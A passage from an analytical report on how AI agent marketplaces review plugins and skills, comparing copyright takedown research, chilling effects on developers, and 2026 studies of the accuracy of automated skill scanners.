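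Most abuse of YouTube's copyright tools comes through the public web form, which anyone can use. In 2025, YouTube's reviewers judged more than 6% of the requests made through the form to be likely false claims of ownership, over ten times the rate for its other copyright tools. Uploaders contested 9.9% of the removals made through the form, compared with 0.51% of Content ID claims. The quality of the claims explains only part of that difference, because uploaders have more reason to contest a removal than a Content ID claim that takes a share of their revenue.

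YouTube limits abuse by restricting who may use its stronger tools. Only 7,626 copyright owners had access to Content ID in 2025, and YouTube evaluates them regularly and revokes access for some. A history of valid requests on the web form helps an owner get access to more powerful tools. Small owners who can't get direct access have to pay an intermediary or search for copies themselves.

The 6% covers only the false claims that reviewers noticed. A skilled impersonator gets past them, at least for a while. Techdirt's *Someone Filed a Bogus DMCA Notice to Kill a Story* (2026) describes a false notice that briefly took down an article about a dubious search-marketing firm. Even a brief removal can keep a news story from most of its readers, since most people read it in the first days.

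Some people may even file false notices for a fee. Van der Sar's *Copyright-Strike-for-Hire* describes a lawsuit between two Miami sellers of photo books about dog breeds. One accuses the other of hiring a contractor to get its accounts banned from Meta's platforms. The contractor allegedly filed takedown notices in the target's name, then offered to withdraw them and identify his client if the target took its pages down for 30 hours so he could collect his fee. These are allegations, but the scheme is plausible. Meta warns users that it terminates repeat infringers where appropriate, so a few notices can threaten a whole business.

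### Over-removal in a laboratory

Records from real platforms seldom show which removals were wrong, so Fiala and Husovec built a small version of notice and takedown in which they knew the right answer in every case. They ran it with 148 students at Tilburg University in the Netherlands in 2018 and 2019.

Students played in pairs. One acted as the platform and saw a maze for 15 seconds before deciding whether it had a solution. "Yes" stood for taking the content down and "no" for keeping it up. Half of the mazes had a solution. The other student acted as the content's creator, had 30 seconds to study the same maze, and could then contest the decision. Nobody mentioned copyright, and the instructions called the players A and B.

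The payments copied the incentives on real platforms. Both players started each round with ten tokens. A takedown cost the creator four tokens, whether or not it was correct. Contesting it cost two more and had only a 25% chance of making the platform look again. Each infringing item that the platform wrongly kept added ten percentage points to its risk of losing all its earnings from a set of five rounds. Those earnings could reach 50 tokens, so each such mistake had an expected cost of up to five tokens, while a wrongful takedown cost the platform at most one.

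All the students first played 15 rounds under these rules. Half of the groups then played 15 more under the same rules. In the other groups, a creator whose complaint failed could now take it to an outside body for a fee of five tokens. If the creator won, the platform had to reverse the takedown and pay the creator eight tokens. Leaving aside the chance that the platform backed down earlier, a creator had to be at least 58% sure of being right to expect to gain from the whole process. This was meant to discourage frivolous complaints.

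These are the results for the last 15 rounds:

| | Ordinary rules | With the outside body |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful takedowns, as a share of first decisions | 30% | 19% |
| Content wrongly kept up, as a share of first decisions | 12% | 18% |
| Takedowns that creators contested | 12% | 44% |
| Final outcomes that were correct | 58% | 75% |
| Platform's average earnings per round | 9.44 | 8.22 |
| Creator's average earnings per round | 7.24 | 8.19 |

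Under the ordinary rules, the students learned to behave like real platforms and users. The share of platforms' decisions that were wrong rose from 28% in the first 15 rounds to 42% in the last 15, and more of the errors were takedowns, because platforms learned that they earned more by being cautious than by being accurate. Creators learned that objecting was pointless, and the share of takedowns they contested fell from 20% to 12%.

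Most of the improvement in the other groups came from the outside body's rulings. Creators appealed to it in 90 of the 97 cases where they could and won 58 times. The threat of an appeal alone made the platforms' first decisions more accurate for easy mazes (from 61% to 74% correct) but not for hard ones, where 15 seconds may not have been enough however hard the student tried. Across all mazes, the platforms' initial error rate fell from 42% to 37%, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

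Total earnings hardly changed, so the scheme mainly moved money from platforms to creators. But Fiala and Husovec programmed the outside body never to make a mistake. Real adjudicators make mistakes, so they would correct fewer errors and add some of their own. The experiment also omitted copyright owners and the public, who might lose when a platform leaves infringing material up.

This omission matters because wrongly kept content rose from 12% to 18% of first decisions. The increase narrowly missed statistical significance, but it is to be expected, because a platform that has to pay for wrongful takedowns will take less down. The outside body could do little about these errors, since creators rarely complain when a platform wrongly decides in their favor. Wrongly kept content probably made up most of the 25% of outcomes that were still wrong at the end.

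Even so, the experiment supports the idea that few users complain because they lack an effective remedy. Students in both groups faced the same kind of takedowns, but those who had an effective remedy contested them almost four times as often. Fiala and Husovec don't claim this is the only explanation. Real users may also stay quiet because the content isn't worth the trouble, because they assume the platform knows the law better, or because they fear retaliation. The EU has since adopted a similar rule for social media and other online platforms.

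### What carries over to plugins and skills

Copyright notices come from people with an interest in the outcome, whereas safety findings usually come from the marketplace's own scanner or reviewers. The abusive notices submitted through YouTube's web form therefore have no close counterpart in OpenAI's daily scans, but they do in reports from outsiders. A developer could report a competing plugin for copying its name, or claim that a competitor's skill steals passwords. If enough reports automatically hid a listing, people would soon sell reports to developers who wanted a competitor hidden.

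YouTube's experience suggests treating outsiders' reports as tips and giving more weight to people whose earlier reports were right. Recording these reports separately from the marketplace's own findings would also help, because a single prolific reporter could distort an error rate as badly as one did in the image-search sample.

Who makes the claim also affects appeals. On YouTube, many uploaders win because the claimant doesn't respond. A marketplace that flags a plugin decides the appeal itself, and it can uphold its own finding without replying to anyone. The same number of mistakes would then lead to fewer successful appeals, so a marketplace with a lower overturn rate than YouTube's isn't necessarily more accurate.

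Two lessons apply more directly. Developers won't file appeals they expect to fail, as in the laboratory. Errors in the underlying records can matter more than errors in the matching. Content ID can recognize a song correctly but send the money to the wrong person because its ownership record is wrong. Similarly, a scanner may correctly detect that a skill asks for a password but have no record of whether the skill needs one.

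The DMCA's timetable doesn't suit dangerous software. Under the DMCA, hosts restore disputed material automatically if the complainant doesn't sue in time. This is tolerable when the worst result is another two weeks of piracy, and YouTube can even hold a disputed video's advertising revenue and pay it to whoever wins. A marketplace has no similar way to contain the harm from stolen passwords, so it shouldn't restore an assistant suspected of stealing them just because a deadline has passed.

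A low threshold for removal can reflect serious harm to users rather than bad incentives. In the formula above, a platform removes too much lawful material because its legal risk is large compared with the harm done by one more copy of a song. But the harm from a malicious skill may be a hundred times the harm from a wrongful removal, so a marketplace that removes skills on slight suspicion may be acting correctly. This reasoning doesn't extend to commercial rules such as the ban on checkout links. It is also safer to make the marketplace pay for lost appeals under those rules, since the payments may lead it to leave more violations up, and these would do less harm than malicious skills.

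## How removals deter developers who broke no rule

A developer who hears that a marketplace rejects harmless plugins may decide not to build one. Legal scholars call this a chilling effect, in which people give up something permitted because they fear enforcement. Counts of removals, appeals and reversals leave out three losses of this kind:

- Products that developers never build, because they expect the marketplace to reject them.
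- Features that developers drop to stay well clear of an unclear rule. The maker of Acme Notes, for example, might leave out a permitted tool for editing notes in case a scanner misreads it.
- Developers who leave after a decision and take their future products elsewhere.

These losses can make a marketplace's records look better. If nervous developers remove every feature that a scanner might misread, the marketplace will issue fewer wrongful rejections, even though its reviewers are no more accurate.

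Review is also meant to deter some developers, such as those planning to publish a password-stealing skill. A fall in submissions after a wave of removals could therefore be good or bad, depending on how many of the missing products would have followed the rules. Researchers can't inspect products that were never made, so the evidence is indirect, and much of it concerns copyright.

### What people say they would do

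*Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online* (Penney, 2017) surveyed 1,212 US internet users over a week in March 2014. Respondents predicted how they would behave in several hypothetical situations, including one in which they personally received a legal notice, much like a copyright takedown notice, about something they had posted.

| Imagined situation | Less likely to speak or write about certain topics | Less likely to share their own work |
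|---|---|---|
| Receiving a legal notice | 75% | 72% |
| Government surveillance | 62% | 60% |
| A vague law against cyberbullying | 39% | 34% |

The last column is the better measure of a chilling effect because sharing one's own photos or songs is nearly always legal, while the "certain topics" that people would avoid might include material they had no right to post.

People also expected to react to notices sent to others. While 81% said they would be more careful about what they said online if they received a notice themselves, 76% said they would be if a friend posted about receiving one. If developers are similar, a developer's forum post about a wrongful removal could affect many others who have never dealt with a reviewer.

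34% of respondents said they would legally challenge a notice they believed was wrong, 36% said they would not, and the rest didn't know. Of those who wouldn't or weren't sure, 81% mentioned the potential cost and 53% wanted to avoid trouble. Willingness to challenge a notice had a fairly strong association with familiarity with internet law, but no significant association with income. This suggests that confidence matters more than money, even though so many people mentioned cost.

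The survey has limits, most of which Penney acknowledges. The respondents were volunteers from a crowdsourcing site rather than a random sample, and no earlier research had validated the questions. Penney's later article on the subject probably uses the same survey, so it doesn't provide independent confirmation. According to a research summary by the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, the later article reports a slightly larger sample (1,296) but the same percentages.

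### What people did after a real notice

For a doctoral thesis, *Chilling Effects in the Internet Age*, Penney also examined real accounts. He drew random samples of takedown notices from 2012 and 2013 that Google or Twitter had acted on, then visited the 500 blogs and 500 Twitter accounts they concerned. One blog carried a malware warning, so he left it out of this analysis.

| State of the account when Penney checked | Blogs | Twitter accounts |
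|---|---|---|
| Disputed material online | 12% | 3% |
| Material offline, account still open | 43% | 56% |
| User had closed, moved or hidden the account | 13% | 11% |
| Platform had suspended the account | 32% | 29% |

Penney treats material that stayed offline as a sign of a chilling effect, because the user could have sent a counter-notice or posted it again. This is weak evidence, since people who knew they had posted a pirated film would leave it offline too. The accounts that users closed themselves are better evidence. Penney judged that fair use or a similar defense was possible or likely for 25% of those blogs and 32% of those Twitter accounts, or about 34 accounts in all. Penney notes that some of these users may have closed their accounts for unrelated reasons. The thesis also has no comparison group of similar accounts that never received a notice.

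The largest study of behavior after a notice is *Do Automated Legal Threats Reduce Freedom of Expression Online?* (Matias, Mou and colleagues, 2023), which covers 9,818 Twitter accounts and 5,171,111 tweets. It uses an interrupted time series, which estimates the level and trend of activity before an event and checks whether either changes afterward. On average, accounts tweeted less after a takedown notice, and their daily number of tweets, which had been rising, began to decline. The Stanford center puts the reduction at 3.2%.

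With so many tweets, chance is unlikely to explain the decline, but two other things could. People are more likely to attract a notice when they are posting a lot, so notices may tend to arrive near a peak in activity, after which posting would have declined anyway. Penney, a co-author, also told Lumen in an interview that the notices dated from January and February 2020, so the following weeks included the start of the pandemic. A comparison with similar accounts that received no notice would help rule out both explanations. Matias and colleagues (2020) called an earlier version of the analysis preliminary and planned such a comparison for a follow-up, but the 2023 abstract still describes only the change over time.

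The researchers also didn't analyze the tweets' content. The missing 3.2% could be lawful remarks, links to pirated films or both, so the study doesn't show how much of the effect was intended deterrence.

### Why the survey and the tweets seem to disagree

Three-quarters of Penney's respondents expected to hold back, but actual tweeting fell by only about 3%. The first figure is a share of people and the second is a drop in tweets, so the two can be consistent. If three-quarters of the account holders had each tweeted 4.3% less, the total would have fallen by 3.2%. The survey is more useful for comparing threats, such as a personal notice and a vague law, than for predicting how much activity a marketplace would lose.

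Willingness to object shows a similar gap. If one copyright notice in ten were wrong and a third of the wrongly accused users objected, as the survey suggests, counter-notices would amount to more than 3% of removals. The company reports mentioned earlier often put them below 1%.

Surveys of people's past behavior give yet another result. In a 2020 French culture ministry report, included in the Stanford center's summary, 58% of internet users who had had an upload blocked said they had challenged the most recent block. Clicking a dispute button takes less courage than swearing a statement under US law, and people may remember the blocks they fought better than those they ignored. Surveys also count each person equally, while a few accounts with thousands of removals can dominate platform records.

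Experiments avoid some of these problems. Festic, Buchi and colleagues ran a field experiment with a representative sample and report causal evidence that people censor themselves under data surveillance. The experiment studied surveillance rather than plugin rejections, but it shows researchers can test for a chilling effect without relying on people's predictions.

### What software developers do about unclear rules

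Khedkar, Soliman and Schlichtig (2026), in *Challenges in Android Data Disclosure*, studied a form in which Android developers must declare what data their apps collect. Google checks the form when it reviews an app. They surveyed 41 developers and analyzed 172 online discussions involving 642 more. In the survey, 24 developers found it difficult to understand or comply with the form, and eight described problems with rejections. One had been threatened with removal for not providing a way to delete users' data, although the app had no data to delete.

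Another developer avoided the form as much as possible, usually by collecting no data, and admitted, "It makes the user experience worse but affordable." This developer clearly dropped a feature, though the outcome isn't necessarily bad, since collecting less data protects users' privacy, which is one purpose of such rules. But the developer did it to avoid the paperwork, not because they had judged the data unnecessary.

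Careful developers may still get into trouble. Khedkar and some of the same colleagues had previously found mistakes in the forms for all 20 of the most downloaded apps on Google Play. If companies with compliance departments make mistakes on the form, a lone developer has good reason to avoid features that make it harder to fill in.

The study can't show how common such decisions are. Only about 10% of the developers the researchers contacted at random on LinkedIn took part, and others came from forums where people were already discussing Google Play. The survey also didn't ask how many features developers had dropped.

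There is better evidence that store rules affect how often honest developers update their apps. For nearly a decade, Apple reset an app's average rating whenever its developer released an update. *platform design can stifle innovation*, an online summary of research on this policy, quotes a developer who complained in 2014 that "we are actively discouraged from updating our apps once they have good ratings". Leyden (2025), in *Platform Design and Innovation Incentives*, studied the effects of Apple's later change to the policy and found that the resets had led to less frequent updates. Developers stood to lose a good rating with each update, rather than their place in the store. A developer whose working plugin might go offline during a review also has something to lose by submitting an update.

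Review times also affect developers' plans. *Caveats in Eliciting Mobile App Requirements* (2020) cites a survey by Al-Subaihin and colleagues in which 54% of respondents said that store rules, including approval time, influenced their release strategy. Some developers may submit a week earlier, while others may combine small improvements into one update or skip them. As described earlier, some Alexa developers moved their changes to their own servers, where no reviewer would see them.

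Evidence about developers who leave is weaker. *Fools gold?* (2014), which draws on forum posts about conflicts with app stores, quotes a claim that for every serious developer leaving Apple's Mac App Store, 50 others were joining. The number is rhetorical, but a marketplace can lose some of its best developers while the total number grows.

Outsiders can also mistake removals for departures. An earlier study attributed a mass disappearance of apps from Google Play to developers leaving because of the EU's privacy law, but *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?* (2022) argues that Google had removed many of those apps itself in a clean-up of outdated software. The marketplace's own records would settle such a question.

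### A developer who withdrew during a safety review

No study seems to have measured how many developers of plugins, skills or connectors give up because of review. Individual cases can show how this happens, but not how often.

The OpenAI forum thread *Has anyone else’s plugin been escalated to OpenAI Trust and Safety team?* concerns an earlier generation of ChatGPT plugins. A developer's submission spent about 12 days with the safety team, which then asked for more changes. The developer closed the submission and stopped developing plugins for the time being, saying that the safety concerns made ambitious features difficult and that approval took too long for a product that needed frequent changes. The developer preferred to build apps directly on OpenAI's API and manage the safety issues alone.

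The thread doesn't show whether the plugin broke a rule, so OpenAI may have been right to ask for changes. Users may still have gotten the product if the developer released it as a separate app. But the marketplace lost a developer, and a count of rejections would not include the case because OpenAI never rejected the final submission.

This developer complained of delay and extra work rather than fear. Penney's thesis discusses an argument by the legal scholar Wendy Seltzer that a procedure can deter people by adding a burden to what they want to do, even if they don't expect punishment. Reassuring developers would do little to reduce this kind of deterrence, which calls for a shorter procedure.

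The developer who started the thread had a different problem. Their plugin had been in the store for about three weeks when they changed a couple of words in its description and resubmitted it with a wrong web address, which made it unavailable. The developer corrected the address, but OpenAI then sent the plugin to the safety team. After four days, with users asking where it had gone, the developer offered to undo the changes. A later post, apparently by the same developer, reports that OpenAI approved the plugin. The delay began with a real error, but a developer who has been through this will probably hesitate to improve a description again.

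### Why strict review may still be worth it

Rules can also encourage people to take part. In Penney's survey, 51% of respondents said the imagined law against cyberbullying would not affect how much of their own work they shared, and about 15% expected to share more. Men were more likely than women to say they would share less. Penney suggests some women might feel safer sharing if the law deterred harassment, though the result could also mean the law would discourage more men.

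Citron and Penney reject the idea that moderating online speech always reduces free expression. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *How Online Harms Regulation Empower Speech and Engagement* goes further and argues that rules against online harm can increase participation, especially by women and minorities, and that any chilling effect is negligible. The small reduction in Twitter activity fits that argument better than the 75% in Penney's survey does.

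The same reasoning could apply to software marketplaces, although none of this research concerns them. Users who have heard about malicious skills may avoid all skills from unknown developers. If strict review makes these users more confident, honest developers gain a larger audience.

Suppose a plugin is worth V to its developer if the marketplace approves it, and an honest developer has a probability r of a final wrongful rejection. The expected value of submitting it is (1 − r) × V. If stricter review raises r from 5% to 10%, V has to rise by only 5.6% to keep the expected value the same, since 0.95 ÷ 0.90 = 1.056. Many developers would accept that exchange.

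However, the average can hide large differences between developers. A developer with an unusual product, which reviewers are more likely to misunderstand, might see r rise from 5% to 40%. That developer would need 58% more from an approved plugin. Strict review could therefore increase the total number of listings by attracting many conventional products, while driving away the most original ones.

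Some restraint by honest developers is useful. If they ask for passwords only when a product needs them, users lose a little convenience, but a malicious skill that asks for one is easier to notice. Removing a harmless link for fear that a reviewer will mistake it for a checkout page has no comparable benefit.

### How a marketplace could measure the effect

A marketplace can observe what developers do before and after its decisions, and it can vary some of those decisions on purpose. Suppose its scanner scores each new skill from 0 to 100 and holds those that score 70 or more. Skills that score 69 and 70 are probably very similar, but only those that score 70 are held. The marketplace can estimate the effect of a hold by comparing what the two groups of developers do next, a method economists call regression discontinuity.

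If 52% of 400 developers just below the threshold publish something new in the next six months, compared with 44% of 400 developers just above it, the hold seems to have reduced later publishing by eight percentage points. The 95% interval runs from about one to 15 points, so a marketplace would need a larger sample for a precise estimate.

The comparison works only under certain conditions:

- It has to use the score from the first scan. Developers who edit a skill until it scores 69 would otherwise end up in the wrong group.
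- The hold has to be the only thing that changes at the threshold. If a score of 70 also sends the skill to a stricter reviewer, the two effects are mixed.
- Auditors who don't know the scores should check the original skills. The marketplace can then look separately at developers who broke no rule, since discouraging the others may be exactly what it wanted.

The result also applies only to developers near the threshold, not to someone whose obviously harmless skill scored 95 by mistake.

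A randomized experiment with notices would be easier to interpret. The marketplace could send half of the rejected developers its usual notice and the other half one that identifies the affected tool and explains how to fix it. Penney (2019), in *Privacy and Legal Automation*, reports that information about users' rights can reduce the chilling effect of copyright notices, so a more detailed notice is worth testing. The marketplace would need about 1,600 developers in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 55% in the share who later publish. It should also audit what they submit next, in case the details help dishonest developers hide violations.

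When a developer resubmits a rejected plugin, the marketplace can use its own files to list the tools and permissions the developer removed. Auditors can then check whether a random sample of them had broken any rule. If 30 of 100 deleted tools had broken none, reviewers and scanners are depriving users of a substantial number of permitted features. This check would still miss features that developers removed before the first submission.

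Products that nobody builds are the hardest to count. One approach is to compare the number of new listings before and after a rule change, as *Scale, Concentration, and Entry Timing in the Shopify App Ecosystem* (2026) does. In August 2021 Shopify, an online shopping platform, stopped taking a commission on developers' first million dollars of revenue. New listings averaged 262.6 a month in the year before the change and 261.2 in the year after. The share of apps leaving each month rose from 0.3% to 0.4%, in line with a general upward trend.

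If a financially significant change had no visible effect on new listings, a modest change in review would probably be hard to detect in monthly totals. A marketplace could learn more by introducing stricter review in some randomly chosen categories a few months before the others and comparing new submissions between the two groups. It would also have to check whether developers were moving products to categories with easier review.

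It could also contact people who verified their identity or started a draft but never submitted it. Their answers would be as open to doubt as those in any survey, but they would be describing a decision they had actually made. Those who had lost interest could usefully be compared with those who blamed the rules.

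## How accurate automated scanners of agent listings are

At many marketplaces a scanner makes the first finding about a product, and sometimes the only one, so developers have more reason to fear wrongful rejection if scanners often flag harmless products. In 2026 several research teams measured how often scanners are wrong. Nearly all of them studied skills, whose files anyone can download and read. The results may not hold for connectors, because the developer keeps the program behind an MCP server.

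### What each kind of scanner inspects

ClawHub uses three kinds of scanner. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) describes what each one inspects and what it leaves unresolved. Koc, Rivera and colleagues work for the OpenClaw Foundation and for NVIDIA, which makes one of the scanners. Researchers also use a fourth kind, which runs the skill and monitors what happens.

| Kind of scanner | What it inspects | What it can find | What it leaves open |
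|---|---|---|---|
| Static rules | Text and code, without running them | Dangerous commands, exposed passwords, untrusted download sources | Whether the skill needs these for its purpose |
| Antivirus engines | Bundled files and web addresses | Known malware, addresses with a bad reputation | Whether the instructions give the agent too much power |
| Language-model reviewers | Instructions and declared capabilities | Excessive permissions, undisclosed behavior | What happens when the skill runs |
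| Behavioral tests | A trial run in a sealed environment | Programs started, files changed, network connections attempted | Anything the trial didn't reach |

Behavioral tests take the most work. Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Wears Markdown*, had an AI agent try each skill on dummy data in an isolated container for up to five minutes while other software recorded the effects. If an instruction would have sent real credentials to someone, the agent skipped it and noted the command. The note shows what the skill's instructions were, which is weaker evidence than observing the effect. A clean run is even weaker evidence, because five minutes may not be enough to trigger harmful behavior.

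Malware scanners, static rules and scanners that use language models often disagree because they look for different things. Koc and colleagues compared VirusTotal, static rules and NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which uses a language model, on 67,453 ClawHub skills. SkillSpector flagged 49% of the skills, while the other two each flagged less than 8%. Only 0.69% of the skills were flagged by all three.

One of the skills copies a user's meeting notes to local files, using the login from the user's desktop app. SkillSpector gave it a risk score of 100, yet ClawHub's final verdict was "clean". The two results are compatible because the skill discloses that it uses sensitive data. SkillSpector's flags, like ClawHub's risk levels, don't mean that a skill is malicious, so a reader who counts them all as malware is misreading the results, and that mistake is not a scanner error.

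ClawHub judged 206 of the skills malicious. VirusTotal had flagged 150 of these and SkillSpector only 14. These counts don't establish that VirusTotal is more accurate, because the language model that issues ClawHub's verdicts takes the scanners' findings into account. No scanner had flagged 50 of the 206 skills, and the verdicts on those were based on other information, such as where the skill came from.

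### Flag rates from 6% to 47%

In March 2026, ClawHub's scan reports classed 46.8% of its skills as suspicious. The share was 23% at Skills.sh and 6% at SkillsDirectory, two marketplaces that mostly link to skills stored on the code-hosting site GitHub. These figures come from *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026), a study of 238,180 different skills from the three marketplaces and GitHub itself.

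Some of that spread may reflect real differences. About 44% of ClawHub's skills contained a script, compared with 12% to 16% elsewhere. To separate the scanners from the skills, Holzbauer and colleagues compared the results of five scanners on the same 27,111 skills from Skills.sh:

| Number of scanners that flagged the skill | Skills |
|---|---|
| None | 18,709 |
| One | 6,032 |
| Two | 1,629 |
| Three | 540 |
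| Four | 168 |
| All five | 33 |

A marketplace would have acted against 31% of these skills if it acted on a flag from any one scanner, and 0.1% if it waited for all five to agree. The table doesn't show which policy is more accurate, because scanners that look for different things can disagree without any of them being wrong.

Flags are more common still when skills are grouped by repository (a project folder on GitHub). At least one scanner had flagged 19% of the Skills.sh skills with scan results, but 46% of repositories contained at least one flagged skill. Among repositories behind the most installed skills, the share was 61%. The chance of a false flag also rises with the number of skills a developer publishes, which matters when a marketplace can restrict a whole publisher over one finding, as ClawHub can. If a scanner wrongly flags 5% of harmless skills, and its mistakes are independent,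 a developer with 20 harmless skills has a 64% chance of at least one false flag.

Flag rates also change over time, so one month's rate doesn't reliably predict the next. VirusTotal flagged 36% of the ClawHub skills for which Holzbauer and colleagues had its results. In data Koc and colleagues gathered at the end of May, it flagged 8%. ClawHub may have removed many flagged skills, the thousands of newer skills may have been safer, or VirusTotal may have changed its analysis.

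### Reading the surrounding project

Many skills belong to a larger software project, and a command that looks alarming by itself may make sense there. A skill that deletes cloud servers is less suspicious inside a project for managing cloud servers. Holzbauer and colleagues therefore checked whether flagged skills fit the repositories that contained them.

The researchers began with cases that both Cisco's Skill Scanner and their own language-model reviewer had rated as high risk. They excluded ClawHub's skills because those come without a repository. They then drew a random sample of 3,000 from the remaining cases and could download the project for 2,887 of them. A language model read extracts from the skill, the project's introduction and up to three other files, and judged whether they matched.

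Of the 2,887 cases, 15 (0.52%) remained suspicious. In these, the skill matched its project, but the project itself looked suspicious and wasn't a security tool. The figure depends on that definition. Another measure, which combined the match with the project's age and popularity, gave 121 cases (4.2%) a low score. A cautious marketplace might review those as well.

In a small human check, two researchers independently reviewed a random sample of 20 repositories from the flagged set. Two were no longer available, and the researchers judged the other 18 harmless. Even with no harmful repositories among those 18, the true share in the flagged set could be as high as about 15%. Most of the flags were therefore very likely false alarms, but the check can't confirm a figure as low as 0.52%.

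Holzbauer and colleagues warn that their method doesn't establish which skills are malicious, since a project can look harmless and still hide something. They treat the score as a way to sort alerts. The method cost only about $24 for the whole sample.

### Three scanners compared with human reviewers

Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, tested the three scanners ClawHub was using in June 2026: a language-model reviewer, a set of static rules and VirusTotal. All three gave a usable result for 61,990 skills, and they disagreed on 23,702 (38%) of these. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 skills, and all three flagged only 446.

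Most of these flags were mild. The language-model reviewer labeled 22,862 skills "suspicious" and one "malicious". Xiong and Zhang count both labels as flags, so a developer whose skill is among the 24,148 hasn't necessarily been accused of anything.

When scanners disagree about a skill, at least one must be wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. To find out, the researchers needed skills whose files they could match exactly to the version the scanners had seen, and only 276 qualified. They drew 180 of these, including some that no scanner had flagged. Two people, with five and seven years of experience, labeled each skill without seeing the scanners' results, then discussed their disagreements. They decided that 69 deserved a flag and 111 did not.

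The next table gives the results, weighted to represent all 276 skills. Sensitivity is the share of skills the scanner flagged among those that deserved a flag. Specificity is the share it did not flag among the rest.

| Scanner | Precision | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model reviewer | 67% (56–78%) | 61% (53–70%) | 81% (76–87%) |
| Static rules | 75% (57–92%) | 22% (17–27%) | 95% (92–99%) |
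| VirusTotal | 51% (39–63%) | 25% (19–31%) | 85% (81–88%) |

The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals. No scanner was best on all three measures. The static rules raised few false alarms but missed nearly four in five of the skills that the reviewers would have flagged. The language-model reviewer found the most of these skills but wrongly flagged almost one in five of the others. The reviewers would have flagged 24% of the skills that no scanner flagged.

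That last figure sounds worse than it is because the two reviewers used "flag" broadly. They flagged a skill if it raised a definite concern that a person should look at, such as a risk to privacy or money, whether the skill was malicious or just careless. The 24% is therefore not an estimate of how much malware the scanners missed, and VirusTotal's sensitivity of 25% is low partly because the test included problems that antivirus engines don't look for.

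The pool was also limited to skills that had stayed unchanged since March, which made up fewer than one in 200 of the skills that all three scanners covered. Nobody knows whether the scanners do better or worse on skills that developers keep updating.

### Why most flags are wrong when bad listings are rare

The precision figures in that table depend on the share of skills in the pool that should have been flagged. That share was about 39%, calculated from the three rates. If it had been 1%, with the same sensitivity and specificity, the language-model reviewer's precision would have been about 3% instead of 67%.

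The general formula uses the base rate b, the sensitivity s and the false-positive rate f, which is the share of harmless listings that a scanner flags:

precision = (b × s) ÷ (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

When malicious listings are rare, a scanner that wrongly flags even a modest share of harmless listings can produce more false flags than there are malicious listings.

In a benchmark published in November 2026, Truong-Le and colleagues tested several scanners on 80 malicious and 60 benign skills. Cisco's Skill Scanner in its default configuration caught 73 of the malicious skills (91%) but also flagged 33 of the benign ones (55%). Of its 106 flags, 73 were correct.

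Now suppose a marketplace has 10,000 listings and 1% of them are malicious. The scanner would catch about 91 of the 100 malicious listings. It would also flag 55% of the 9,900 harmless ones, or 5,445. About 91 of some 5,500 flags would then be right, for a precision of roughly 1.6%. The same calculation for two other systems in the benchmark gives:

| System | Malicious skills caught | Benign skills flagged | Precision on the benchmark | Precision if 1% are malicious |
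|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco scanner, default | 73 of 80 | 33 of 60 | 69% | 1.6% |
| Cisco scanner with a small language model | 68 of 80 | 40 of 60 | 63% | 1.3% |
| Truong-Le and colleagues' own system | 68 of 80 | 5 of 60 | 93% | 9.3% |

Their own system combines static rules, the trial run described above and a group of language-model agents that assess the evidence. It is clearly better, but about nine in ten of its flags would still be wrong. Its false-positive rate is also uncertain because it was measured on only 60 benign skills. The 95% interval runs from about 4% to 18%, which puts the precision somewhere from under 5% to about 19%.

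If 1% of listings are harmful, a scanner with the same sensitivity would have to flag fewer than one in 100 harmless listings for half of its flags to be right. A benchmark of 60 benign skills is too small to show that a scanner meets this standard, because even one that flagged none of them could have a true false-positive rate of almost 5%.

A marketplace can calculate a ceiling on a scanner's precision without knowing its accuracy. If 1% of listings are malicious and the scanner flags 46.8% of all listings, at most about 1 in 47 flags can be correct. If it flags 6%, the ceiling is 1 in 6.

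A scanner with low precision can still be useful. In the example, the 4,464 listings that Cisco's scanner didn't flag would include about nine malicious ones, so an unflagged listing would be only a fifth as likely to be malicious as the average listing. But someone would have to check 5,536 flagged listings to find the 91 malicious ones, which would take more than 900 hours at ten minutes each. Rejecting every flagged listing automatically would avoid that work but remove more than half the directory.

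### What the trial runs added

Truong-Le and colleagues also tested their system with some of its evidence withheld, using the same language models each time:

| Evidence given to the language models | Malicious skills caught (of 80) | Benign skills flagged (of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| The skill's content only | 54 | 21 |
| Content and static rules | 28 | 3 |
| Content and the trial run | 63 | 5 |
| All three | 68 | 5 |

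The trial run reduced both false alarms and missed malicious skills. The static rules alone made the system far too cautious, but combined with the trial run they helped it find five more malicious skills. The researchers ran each skill only once, so repeating the test might give different results.

One of the five false alarms concerned a skill for looking up research. Its setup instructions were to download and run an installer from the supplier's website, and the skill used a password-like key to reach an outside service. Both are routine in legitimate software but also occur in malicious skills. The system's report described the installation command as harmless in one finding and as an attack in another. The final verdict was "malware", with a score of 92 out of 100.

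Some of the benign labels may be wrong too. Two-thirds of the benign skills in the full collection came from a public list of recommended skills, and the researchers didn't check them for malware. If a few were malicious, some of the flags counted as false alarms may have been correct.

### The same scanner in three different tests

Error rates from a benchmark are tempting to treat as fixed properties of a scanner. Three research teams tested Cisco's scanner in 2026 and got very different results:

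| Test | Malicious skills caught | Benign skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Truong-Le and colleagues, default setting | 73 of 80 (91%) | 33 of 60 (55%) |
| *MalSkills* | 93 of 97 (96%) | 22 of 94 (23%) |
| Etteib and colleagues | 10 of 65 (15%) | 0 of 13 |

The last row comes from *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, 2026). Its sample consisted of skills that the team's own detectors had flagged, which favored those detectors over Cisco's. The studies also used different settings. For example, Truong-Le and colleagues counted a single alert of any severity as a flag, while *MalSkills* paired the scanner with a much stronger language model. A scanner that caught 96% of malware in one test may therefore catch far less for a company that buys it.

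A scanner's error rate can be higher or lower in a real marketplace than on a benchmark. On a benchmark of 200 skills, the scanner presented in *MalSkills* wrongly flagged 5% of the benign ones. On 150,108 skills from seven marketplaces, it produced 220 false alarms, compared with the roughly 7,500 expected at the benchmark rate. The benign skills in the benchmark were popular, so they probably do more than the average skill and look riskier as a result.

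Etteib and colleagues set their detector's threshold so strictly that it raised no false alarms among 120 benign skills in the laboratory. On real marketplaces, however, 17% of the flags that their reviewers could clearly classify as malicious or harmless were false alarms.

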